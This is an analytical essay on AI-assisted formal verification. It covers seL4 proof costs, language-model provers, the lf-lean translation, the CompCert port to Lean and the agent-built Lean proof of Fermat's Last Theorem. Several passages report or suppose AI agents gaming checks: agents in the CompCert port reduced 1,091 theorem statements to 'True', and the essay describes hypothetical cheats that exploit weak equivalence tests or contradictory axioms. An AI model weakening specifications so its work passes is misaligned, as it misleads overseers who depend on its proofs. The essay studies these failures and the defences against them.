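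Automatic tools later showed that the compiled binary matches the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. The team also proved that the abstract specification guarantees integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can learn data without permission). Refinement carries these properties down to the binary, and Klein and colleagues found it much easier to prove them about the specification than about the code directly. The proof still relies on a simplified model of the hardware with no caches, boot process or clock, so it does not rule out timing leaks.

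### Twenty person-years, or eleven

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and leaves out the assembly and the boot code. The proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages. The verification took about 20 person-years over four years, and the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years.

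Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, thinks people misuse these numbers. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, notes that people wrote only 165,000 of the 200,000 lines and software generated the rest. Nine of the twenty person-years also went largely into reusable libraries, such as those for arithmetic on fixed-size machine words. That leaves eleven person-years for the seL4 kernel, or roughly one for every 770 lines of C. Twenty is the better estimate only for a team that would also have to build the libraries.

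An earlier post, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), estimates that design, programming and proof together cost under $400 per line of code, excluding libraries and tools, or about $3.5 million for the whole kernel. Pistachio, a comparable kernel without a proof, had cost between a third and a half as much per line. But by Klein and colleagues' comparison, seL4 cost about five times as much as good ordinary embedded software. That is affordable for a small program that aircraft depend on but far too much for most software, which is Kleppmann's point about the cost of bugs.

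### Keeping the proof up to date

The original twenty person-years of work produced a proof of one version of the kernel on one type of processor. Developers then kept changing the kernel, and *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) points out that every change to a proof takes additional work. By 2017 the proofs had grown to over 600,000 lines, while the kernel still had only about 10,000 lines of C. The growth came from new theorems, features and processors.

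Some of these extensions took years. In 2017 Klein and colleagues listed real-time scheduling among the kernel's recent additions. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, announced in June 2026 that it had verified the version with this feature, but only for RISC-V processors. For AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design, the company finished functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. The team had already proved all three for an older Arm design. We can't infer the hours of work from these dates, but proving known theorems for a new processor clearly still required experts.

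Other changes now require almost no proof work. According to the abstracts of the 2025 seL4 Summit, Gerwin Klein reported that the share of Arm platforms with a verified kernel had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. One new platform needed no work from proof engineers. If a proof is general enough, it can cover a new chip, just as the proof about `double` covers every n. So how much work a repair takes depends a lot on whether someone anticipated the change.

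### Does effort grow with the square of size?

The seL4 kernel has also supplied most of the evidence on how proof effort grows. Klein and colleagues bring together three studies, all from before language models could write proofs:

- Specification and code grow together. For each operation that programs can request, the length of its specification is roughly proportional to the length of its C code (the correlation is above 0.9).
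- Effort is roughly proportional to lines of proof. Across the main parts of the project, a straight line accounts for 91% of the variation in person-weeks.
- The length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement.

The last result comes from Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, taken from the seL4 kernel and from the two largest software verifications in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. They measured a statement by the number of different definitions it involves. They measured a proof by all the lines needed to establish the statement, including the lemmas underneath it. In every project, the best fit was roughly

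proof size = a · (statement size)²

If a statement with 200 definitions takes 1,000 lines to prove, one with 400 takes about 4,000. The curve can fit very closely, accounting for 94% of the variation in proof size for the invariants of the abstract specification, where proofs run to tens of thousands of lines. But the constant a differs widely between projects, so a curve fitted to one project can't predict proof sizes in another.

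The fit also depends on ignoring any definition that the proof never used. Matichuk and colleagues made this correction because engineers often state lemmas in more detail than necessary, and without it the relation is usually much weaker. The correction makes prediction harder, since nobody knows which definitions a proof will use until it is written. Klein and colleagues answer that an experienced engineer could guess. They also cite a later study of the whole archive, which found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of 200 collections of proofs, though the collections that fitted best were mostly about software.

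Heiser finds the quadratic growth intuitive, because every operation has to preserve every invariant. A kernel with 100 operations and 50 invariants needs about 5,000 lemmas, one for each pair of operation and invariant. With twice as many of each, it needs 20,000.

If proof size grew with the square of specification size for whole programs, it would be a serious problem for symmetric scaling. A kernel ten times as large would have a specification about ten times as large and need a hundred times as much proof and effort. Extrapolating from seL4, a kernel with 85,000 lines of C would take 1,100 person-years. AI would have to cut the labour per line of proof by 99% to bring this back to eleven, and the next tenfold increase in size would need another 99% cut.

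There are good reasons to doubt this extrapolation. Matichuk and colleagues compared lemmas within a project, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the size of a system's specification. Heiser's figures for other hand-verified systems allow a crude check. The specification of seL4 is 4,900 lines long, and that of SeKVM, a verified part of a virtual machine monitor, is 1,700. The square rule predicts that seL4 needs about 8 times as much proof as SeKVM, and it has about 7 times as much. But the rule also predicts that seL4 needs 12 times as much proof as CertiKOS, another verified kernel, and it has only 1.7 times as much. Three systems are too few to confirm or reject the rule, especially since each team chose its own way of writing specifications.

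Splitting a large program into modules can reduce the effort of proving it correct. For a specification of size S split into k equal modules, the square rule makes the effort proportional to k · (S/k)² = S²/k. Ten modules, each the size of the seL4 kernel, would then take 110 person-years instead of 1,100. If developers keep modules at a fixed size and add more of them, the effort grows in proportion to the program's size. Heiser warns that this is oversimplified, because the modules' specifications add up to more than the original one and someone has to prove that the modules work together.

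Heiser doubts that splitting would help the seL4 kernel itself, where almost everything is connected to everything else. The designers of a microkernel move nearly everything separable out of it, so it is a poor guide to a web server or an office program, which should be easier to divide. The square rule looks most plausible for small, tightly connected programs, which rarely grow tenfold.

AI could also weaken the link between lines of proof and effort. The person-week figures describe human experts, who wrote about 15,000 lines a year. If a language model writes the lines, a quadratic increase in proof length could still take little effort at the sizes people care about, as long as a person doesn't have to supply the ideas.

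### What language models can prove

Three projects in 2026 tested language models on lemmas from the seL4 kernel's proof. Each removed the human proof of a lemma, asked a model for a new one and used Isabelle to check it. Earlier results had been poor. GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 lemmas in Selene, a 2024 benchmark made up of lemmas with short proofs.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) presents the simplest system, AutoReal-Prover. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that runs on local hardware, on about 200,000 steps from existing proofs, each explained in words. The model writes a whole proof at once and gets up to 256 attempts per lemma. It proved 341 of 660 lemmas, or 52%. It proved 37% within five attempts, and doubling the limit from 128 to 256 added less than two percentage points.

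Zhang and colleagues tested every lemma in one important file from each part of the project, so the test didn't favour easy lemmas. The model proved 72% of the lemmas in a file about the kernel's objects and capabilities, 54% in a file of invariants and 43% in a file on confidentiality. For the refinement from the executable specification to C, it proved 13 of 46, or 28%. The proofs it found averaged only two steps.

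In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much higher score with a search that builds proofs one step at a time. A retrained 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, proposes 128 next steps for each proof state. When Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries to repair it, for instance by replacing an invented lemma name with the most similar real one. It also looks for counterexamples so that it can abandon false goals. In one search, 44% of the 8,445 steps the model proposed led to a state that the search had already reached, and just over half of the remaining states were unprovable.

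If the search fails, the system passes its best unfinished states to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that sends goals to conventional automatic provers. The combination proved 2,167 lemmas, or 77.6%. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%, more than half as many.

*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. At each step, the method searches past proofs for points where the goal had a similar structure and shows the language model how those proofs continued. Ahn and colleagues tested it on lemmas at three levels of difficulty. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it proved 85 of 100 lemmas at the easiest level and 40 of 100 at the middle one. With the newer GPT-4.1, it proved only 69 and 33. Ahn and colleagues suspect that their detailed instructions held the stronger model back. They tried the hardest level only with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which proved 7 of 23.

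| System | Language model | Lemmas proved | Harder lemmas | Computing per lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoReal-Prover (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, retrained | 341 of 660 (52%) | 28% for refinement to C | up to 256 attempts |
| Tree search (He and colleagues) | Mistral-7B, retrained, plus Sledgehammer | 2,167 of about 2,800 (78%) | about 20% where the human proof exceeds ten lines | 139 minutes on average for a successful proof |
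| PROMISE (Ahn and colleagues) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 125 of 200 (63%) | 40% at the middle level | about 30 model queries |
| PROMISE (Ahn and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 120 of 223 (54%) | 30% at the hardest level | about 30 model queries |

The systems were tested on different lemmas, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Few prices are available, because small models run on a laboratory's own hardware. The search by He and colleagues reportedly cost about $4.10 per lemma attempted when they paid for DeepSeek or GPT-4o by the token. With the full set of tools, DeepSeek's model proved 52% of a sample of 200 lemmas, so each proved lemma cost roughly $8. Ahn and colleagues count about 67,000 lemmas and theorems in the current repository. Trying each one once would cost around $275,000, much less than the original project cost, but would leave most of the hard ones unproved.

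The system built by He and colleagues proved 77.6% of the lemmas, but those lemmas account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. The human proofs averaged about three lines for the lemmas it solved and more than fifteen for those it didn't. Effort on the original project was roughly proportional to lines of proof, so 36% is a much better estimate than 78% of the labour the system would save.

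He and colleagues also give a figure of 71%, from an experiment in which the system completes proofs that a person has started. This seems too generous. It gives a one-line lemma the same weight as a hundred-line lemma. The opening lines also came from finished proofs, so they were always the start of a proof that works, whereas an engineer can spend a day on an opening that doesn't.

### Had the models seen the proofs?

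The repository is public, so the underlying models' original training may well have included the proofs, but there is little sign that the models could reproduce them. Before retraining, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B proved 1 of 105 invariant lemmas, and Mistral-7B proved essentially none even with tree search. Both teams kept the proofs of the test lemmas out of the retraining data.

Zhang and colleagues found that 94% of AutoReal-Prover's proofs differed from the human version, though changing a single tactic was enough to count as a difference. Work by He and colleagues found that generated proofs resembled the human ones less as proofs got longer, which is the opposite of what memorization would produce. In one case, the human proof was a single line that relied on several specialized lemmas, and the search found a 29-step proof that used none of them.

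Near-copies are a bigger worry. PROMISE hides the target lemma's own proof, but large projects contain many lemmas that are almost the same. In Ahn and colleagues' main example, the system had to prove that a kernel call preserves the kernel's invariants. It retrieved a lemma whose statement differs only in one type and whose proof is identical word for word. Using such a lemma is legitimate, and a human engineer would do the same, but success in these cases is little evidence that the system can prove lemmas with no near-copy.

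The best control for this comes from He and colleagues. Some of their test lemmas were from parts of the project that contributed no retraining data, and the system still proved about 70% of them. So it had learned something more general than particular proofs, though these parts use the same libraries and style as the rest.

Someone would have to repeat these checks for current frontier models, since larger models can memorize far more. The real-time version that Proofcraft finished in June 2026 would be a good test for models trained before then. The AArch64 confidentiality proof would be less suitable, because the proof for the older Arm design has been public for years.

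### Lemmas from a finished project

A more serious problem is that all these lemmas come from a finished project. In the running-total version of `double`, the hard part was thinking of the lemma about every starting total. A benchmark built from the finished proof would include that lemma as one problem and the final theorem as another. Both are easy to prove, so a prover could score 100% without having to think of the lemma itself.

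The lemma about swapping capabilities is similar. Its human proof has three steps, which unfold the definition of the swap and then apply a tactic built for this project together with an earlier lemma. The earlier lemma shows that storing a single capability creates no dangling pointers. But first someone had to define "no dangling pointers" in a way that was strong enough to be useful and weak enough to be true, and then prove the earlier lemma. If the team discovered a year later that an invariant was too weak, they had to change it and repair everything that used it. The benchmark contains only the final versions, and nearly all of its statements are true.

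AutoReal-Prover gets even more help than this. Zhang and colleagues give it the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used, to test proof writing separately from the search for relevant facts. On 105 invariant lemmas, the retrained model proved 57 (54%) with this list and 24 (23%) without it. Even without the list, the lemmas it needed already existed, whereas in a new verification many of them wouldn't exist yet.

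Retraining also depends on a finished project. He and colleagues trained on about 26,000 proofs from the seL4 kernel, and a new project starts with none. In *ProofCoder*, Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to a new project, using a coding agent in Rocq on 280 lemmas about C programs. The benchmark has no reference proofs for 200 of these lemmas, though earlier provers had already solved 88 of the 200. The agent proved up to 60% of the 280 lemmas, compared with 47% for the previous best system. But the lemmas were not about the seL4 kernel, and the programs already had annotations such as loop invariants.

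However, the models in these tests were weak even for early 2026. He and colleagues tried two stronger ones, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on the capability-swapping lemma. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages, because they misused the project's own tactic and cited lemmas that don't exist. But neither model could search the repository as an agent would, and He and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a post from the developers of the verification language F*, reports that since late 2025 agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. A current agent would very probably beat 78% on the same lemmas, though it would still be working with invariants that somebody else found.

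The objection is much weaker for maintenance. When a developer changes a few lines of a verified kernel, the invariants, libraries and old proofs already exist, and most of the broken lemmas need small repairs. A system that proves 78% of lemmas overnight could already be very useful for this work. Larger changes, such as real-time scheduling, can require new invariants, and finding those is the hard part. A direct test would be to have a model repair the proofs broken by past changes to the seL4 kernel. The repository contains years of such changes, but none of the three projects used them.

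## The Logical Foundations translation: proof in small pieces

In the tests on the seL4 kernel, people had already written every lemma that the models tried to prove. *lf-lean*, a February 2026 post by the verification company Theorem, describes a project in which software wrote the statements to be proved. Language models translated a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved, piece by piece, that the translation matches the original.

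The textbook *Logical Foundations* teaches functional programming and program proof. Its 17 modules contain 1,276 statements by Theorem's count, which includes definitions as well as theorems. For most theorems, the models translated the statement but not the textbook's proof, so the Lean versions can also serve as a benchmark for other provers.

### From Rocq to Lean and back

Theorem's tool, rocq-dove, handles each statement in five steps:

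1. It derives a specification from the Rocq source. The specification is a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. A language model translates the source into Lean.
3. A converter turns the Lean version back into Rocq, because the specification compares two pieces of Rocq.
4. The model writes a Rocq proof that the original and the converted version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the theorem from step 1 and that it adds no unapproved assumptions. If a check fails, the model revises the translation or the proof.

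The converter works only from Lean to Rocq. Lean reduces programs to a small, explicit core that Rocq can represent, but some features of Rocq are much harder to express in Lean, so the project needs a language model to translate from Rocq to Lean. The converter is also part of the trusted base, because a mistake in it could make the proof apply to something other than the Lean code.

### What counts as equivalent

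Strict equality would be too demanding, because Rocq treats identical data type definitions in two files as two different types. Mathematicians usually handle this with isomorphism. Two types A and B are isomorphic, written A ≅ B, if functions from A to B and from B to A undo each other. A number in Rocq then matches a number in Lean if these functions send one to the other.

But isomorphism is far too weak for theorems. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as the same, so any two true propositions are isomorphic, because you can map the proof of one to the proof of the other. A model asked to translate the theorem that `double n = 2 * n` for every n could answer with 1 = 1 and prove the two isomorphic.

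Theorem's solution is to make the parts match too. If F builds a type out of two other types, its translation F′ has to satisfy

if C ≅ C′ and D ≅ D′, then F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′)

for every choice of C, C′, D and D′. Equations get similar treatment: a′ = b′ translates a = b only if a′ matches a and b′ matches b. So 2 = 2 fails as a translation of 1 = 1, because 2 doesn't match 1. A translation of the theorem about `double` has to mention an equivalent `double` and cover every n.

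This problem also came up when one expert and many AI agents moved the verified compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *CompCert4Lean*, 2026). They had no machine-checked test of equivalence with the original. Their first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to `True`. The code had compiled without errors, partly because the build didn't include the translated files.

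### The 350-fold speed-up

The models translated and verified 1,237 of the 1,276 statements, or 97%, without human help. Of the other 39, six were difficult and blocked the remaining 33. People solved those six by hand in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken about 2.75 person-years, with three months for the translation and the rest for the proofs. Dividing this by 15 hours gives the company's headline figure of a 350-fold speed-up.

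The estimate for the proofs is rough. Theorem surveyed past verification projects and found a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, the textbook's 6,000 or so lines of Rocq statements would take about 2.3 person-years, close to the 2.5 that Theorem reports. The post applies the rate to the 215,000 lines of proof instead, but that would give 84 person-years. At the seL4 kernel's rate of 770 lines of C per person-year, the same 6,000 lines would take nearly eight person-years. That is probably too high, because proving that a textbook definition matches its translation should be much easier than verifying a kernel.

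The 15 hours also cover only the six statements solved by hand, not the work of building rocq-dove and the system that ran the agents. Leaving that work out may be reasonable if other projects reuse the tools, but a first project has to build them. Theorem doesn't report the cost of computing either. The models wrote about seven million lines of Rocq proof during the project, roughly 33 for every line in the final count.

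The published data contain 505,000 lines of proof, including repeat translations of many statements. Theorem estimates that one translation of each statement would take 215,000 lines, or about 36 lines of proof per line of source. The seL4 kernel's proof took about 27 lines per line of C for a much harder theorem, so the models' proofs seem very wordy.

The Lean code is also long, at about 25,000 lines, four times the length of the source. Theorem suspects that rewriting standard definitions was easier for the models than reusing existing ones, and that they used awkward constructions to match the source exactly. Gross (2026), who led the project, calls it a "very big" caveat in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* that the strict test favours structural copies over natural Lean. Students who want a readable version can use *Software Foundations in Lean*, a separate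 edition hosted at the University of Pennsylvania, which includes a complete *Logical Foundations*.

### Dependencies and length

More than 90% of the statements depend on at least one earlier statement. The average is 6.4 dependencies and the maximum is 61.

At first, a model might try to translate and verify a statement together with everything it depended on. Each extra dependency cut the number of successes by a factor of about three, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. Theorem estimates that this approach would have solved less than 20% of the book. Nine may not be a hard limit, though. If each dependency divides the chance of success by three, nine divide it by about 20,000, so a team would expect few or no successes even if success were possible.

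The solution was to give the model dependencies that it had already translated and verified. To translate the theorem about `double`, for example, the model would receive the Lean version of `double` and the proof that it matches the Rocq one, so it would only have to deal with the theorem itself. Rocq checks that the pieces fit together, so if every piece passes, the whole translation is correct. Competition provers get the same advantage from splitting a theorem into lemmas. The amount a model has to handle at once now depends on the size of the largest piece rather than the size of the book.

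With the dependencies out of the way, the length of the new piece was the best predictor of difficulty:

| New lines of Rocq in the statement | Share rated easy |
|---|---|
| 2–4 | 93% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 6 | 85% |
| 7 | 81% |
| 8–13 | 79% |
| 14–16 | 50% |
| 17–19 | 13% |
| 20 or more | 0% |

From 17 lines upwards, most statements were rated hard or needed a human. The drop is very steep, although the ratings are not a controlled measurement, because they reflect how many runs and different set-ups the company tried before a statement was solved.

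So checked interfaces removed much of the difficulty of dependencies but not the difficulty of long pieces. This matters because *Logical Foundations* was already divided into small steps for students, and its average statement is under five lines long. Most software isn't divided this way, and a tightly connected program like the seL4 kernel may be hard to divide.

The 17-line threshold probably reflects the limits of early 2026 models more than the limits of verification. By September, the agents in the CompCert project were working through a source of 149,038 lines. An automatic stage completed 4,267 of 4,738 open proofs before the expert stopped it and opened guided sessions for the remaining 471. In those sessions, the expert mostly chose files and restarted agents, and the agents found the proofs themselves. Wang and colleagues still gave each agent at most four related proofs at a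 time, because larger batches risked filling its context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once).

### Does human oversight stay constant?

Theorem's larger claim is that a specification generator like rocq-dove keeps the work of human oversight constant as the number of AI-written programs, n, grows. People review the generator once, and it then writes a specification for every task of the same kind. Reviewing every program separately would take work proportional to n, so in the notation of computer science, oversight falls from O(n) to O(1).

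This seems right for translation. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues used language models, without a generator, to translate 478 of miniF2F's 488 theorems into Rocq. Experts checked 150 by hand and found three errors. At that rate, the other 328 would contain six or seven more, and finding them would take more expert time. With rocq-dove, nobody has to read the translations to know that they match.

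The CompCert project is a larger example of the same problem. Reviewing and repairing the translated definitions used about 59% of the recorded language-model tokens, more than twice as much as the automatic proof stage. AI agents did most of this reviewing, so it took little human time, and Wang and colleagues think in hindsight that they could have stopped sooner. But in the final review of the list of proofs, 25 of the 166 parts still had no accepted result, and the expert waived the remaining checks. In the team's tests, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code for more than 18,000 programs. This is strong evidence that the compilers behave alike, but the tests don't check the Lean definitions of what C and machine code mean, which the correctness theorem relies on.

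The same approach works for optimisation, where the new program must do what the old one did, but faster. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active running time to improve the Lean compiler, without further human input. The model added three optimisations, including loop unrolling and instruction scheduling, and proved that the compiler's original correctness theorem still held. On 29 test programs, the compiled code ran 11.7% faster than code from the original CompCert. Nobody had to write a new top-level specification, but people did need benchmarks to measure speed, because the theorem covers only correctness.

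A new feature, by contrast, has no older version to match, so someone has to decide what it should do. Theorem argues that as programs grow, many new features are transformations of existing ones, so their specifications follow almost automatically. That is plausible for some features, but the company gives no figure for how many. If a fixed share of tasks need new specifications, oversight will still grow in proportion to n, though more slowly.

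An equivalence proof also carries over any mistakes in the original. That is usually what people want from a translation, but it is dangerous when the original is supposed to define correctness. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks that requires a model's specification to be provably equivalent to a human-written one. It found that 80 of the human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Two specifications also count as equivalent if no program can satisfy either of them.

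One loophole in a generator can affect every task at once. Suppose a Rocq file assumes the real numbers as axioms. A model could define the reals in Lean as the empty set while keeping the axiom that they are not empty. From this contradiction it could prove anything, including every equivalence it was asked for. Theorem's grader has a special check for this trick. Constant oversight is a reasonable aim for well-understood kinds of tasks, but people have to review the generator much more carefully than any single program.

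Six of the 1,276 statements in lf-lean needed a person, and a book ten times as long might have had sixty, so the human labour was not constant either. Stronger models, unlike a specification generator, will reduce that number.

### The comparison with METR's time horizons

Theorem also argues that verified software is catching up with ordinary AI-written software. Its comparison uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in a January post that this horizon has doubled every six to seven months over the long run on software and research tasks.

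Theorem placed lf-lean and three older verification benchmarks, AlphaVerus, FVAPPS and VERINA, on METR's chart. For each, the company timed people on the hardest problems AI had solved. It counted the time to write the program but not the proof, so that verified and unverified software would be compared on the same kind of work. A line with METR's slope drawn through the three older projects runs below METR's own line. A curve fitted to all four projects rises faster and closes much of the gap.

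So the faster trend depends on one new data point, from the company's own project. The measure is also different, because METR measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time, and the hardest problem that AI has ever solved is likely to be well beyond that. In lf-lean, the models often had several runs and set-ups. Theorem acknowledges that the textbook was probably in the models' training data, though the proofs of equivalence would not have been. A translator also has an original to follow, unlike a programmer building something new.

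An appendix to the post gives lf-lean a time horizon of three person-months. But this is the total for 1,276 separate statements, which average about 24 minutes each, so it doesn't show that a model can complete a single three-month task.

METR's side of the chart is uncertain too. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model on Theorem's chart, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, because METR's trend covers many models and a huge range of task lengths, a protection that four verification projects don't provide.

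Theorem also has an interest in the result, because it is building AI for program verification and argues in its post for training models on the kind of task that rocq-dove generates. That is a reason to be careful with the parts that depended on the company's choices, such as whom to time and which curve to draw, but not to doubt the proofs, which are public and which anyone can run through Rocq.

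Later evidence supports the general direction better than the chart does. Eureka has since solved nearly all of VERINA, one of the three older benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra has extended a real verified compiler. Neither result includes human timings like METR's, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

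## Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: thirteen million lines in eleven days

*Logical Foundations* was already divided into small steps when Theorem's models translated it. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents had to find the steps themselves for a much harder proof, that of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. His proof is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier research, much of it missing from Lean's libraries.

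### The route of the proof

The agents did not look for a new proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that they followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. Use these numbers to define a curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve.
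2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain system of symmetries attached to this curve can't be broken into simpler ones.
3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with an unusual amount of symmetry.
4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet uses both facts to produce another modular form, of a kind called weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so the solution can't exist either.

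Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, reviewed the result in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena. He notes that the argument in the Lean files works only for primes from 17 upwards, but people had already formalized a proof for the smaller ones.

The agents proved the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. This saved a lot of work but made the results less useful to anyone else.

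### How dozens of agents shared one proof

The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform from the research group of Tianyi Peng, who works at Columbia University and Anthropic.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why many agents can't simply fill in the `sorry` placeholders in a shared set of files. Whenever a file changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents working on the same files get in each other's way. Prove2Me instead stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, as a "card" that nobody can edit after publication.

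The earlier theorem that 6 divides the product of three consecutive numbers would be one card, and the lemmas about divisibility by 2 and by 3 would be two more. One agent can prove the theorem from the two lemmas before anyone has proved them. Other agents can work on the lemmas at the same time, without compiling the theorem. Once both lemmas have proofs, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

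The main danger in this arrangement is a false lemma, because agents can spend days building on something that can't be proved. So before the agents started work on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. But on the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Two days earlier, an agent had found a false statement at about 10 a.m., and by 1 p.m. the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

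The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They often underestimated their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that night. They proved the last open lemma at ten in the evening on August 17 and Fermat's Last Theorem within seconds after that.

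The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,511 of them. The finished proof has about 13.4 million lines of Lean, or around 10.5 million without automatically generated text. It also contains about 533,000 small lemmas, each local to one proof file.

The amount of human work depended very little on the number of lines. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other Lean. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents relied on earlier human work, including Mathlib, a published proof and 106 files that they adapted from Buzzard's project and the earlier formalization. Nobody had to review the 29,511 statements, because the final build also derives Mathlib's own statement of the theorem, so a badly chosen intermediate definition couldn't weaken the result.

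### What the run probably cost

Anthropic did not publish a price for the run, but it did report that the agents wrote about six billion output tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. For a rough estimate, we can use Anthropic's 2025 list prices for its strongest models, which were $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5:

- 6,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $150,000
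- 6,000 million tokens × $75 per million = $450,000

The agents also had to reread files and notes as they worked. For both models, rereading recently processed text cost a fiftieth as much per token as writing new text. If the agents reread 50 tokens for every token they wrote, the total doubles, to between $300,000 and $900,000. The real ratio could be higher, so $900,000 is not an upper limit.

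A range of $150,000 to $900,000 is $5 to $30 per theorem. It also implies about 200,000 output tokens per theorem, close to what DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used on 32 attempts at a single competition problem.

Buzzard received £1 million (about $1.3 million) for five years and wonders whether Anthropic spent more. By this estimate, the successful run probably cost less at list prices. The estimate leaves out the failed attempts, salaries and the development of Prove2Me, so the whole project may well have cost more.

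Smaller formalizations are already very cheap. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a well-known result in number theory, in three days. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on two subscriptions formalized a textbook in 13 days, in 151,000 lines of Lean. They price this at $400, compared with about $100,000 for an earlier project that used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines. Most of that gap shouldn't be read as a like-for-like saving, because the earlier project paid by the token instead of a flat subscription rate, and the models and books were different.

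### What Buzzard's project is for

Buzzard's project runs from 2024 to 2029, and its funders never expected a complete proof. Buzzard promised to reduce the theorem to results already known in the 1980s, and Anthropic's proof goes much further by assuming nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. But Buzzard is doing work that the agents did not do. He is formalizing a more modern proof, adding general definitions from number theory to Mathlib, and writing a document that lets people explore the argument.

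Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, and thinks the formalization adds essentially nothing to mathematics itself. Buzzard is excited about formalizing newer papers, some of which rely on results that experts supposedly know but nobody has written down. Those priorities seem right to me, because a checked proof is most useful where people have real doubts.

### Building the proof and checking it

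Prove2Me checks each card only against the statements it imports, so a "proved" mark didn't rule out circular arguments, in which one lemma relies on a second that relies on the first. To rule these out, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform and then built the whole proof as a single Lean project. The result passed checks by the comparator tool and by nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

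Building the proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard says this is nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib takes. He also found Lean sluggish when moving between files, even on a machine of about that size that Anthropic had provided. Few mathematicians have such a computer, but renting one costs roughly $5 to $7 an hour, so a full build costs about $40, a tiny fraction of what it cost to find the proof.

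On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an even larger proof, this time of the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude. It is 17.5 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is ½. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that no paper accompanied the proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, so this proof took far more expert attention than the Fermat one.

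A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

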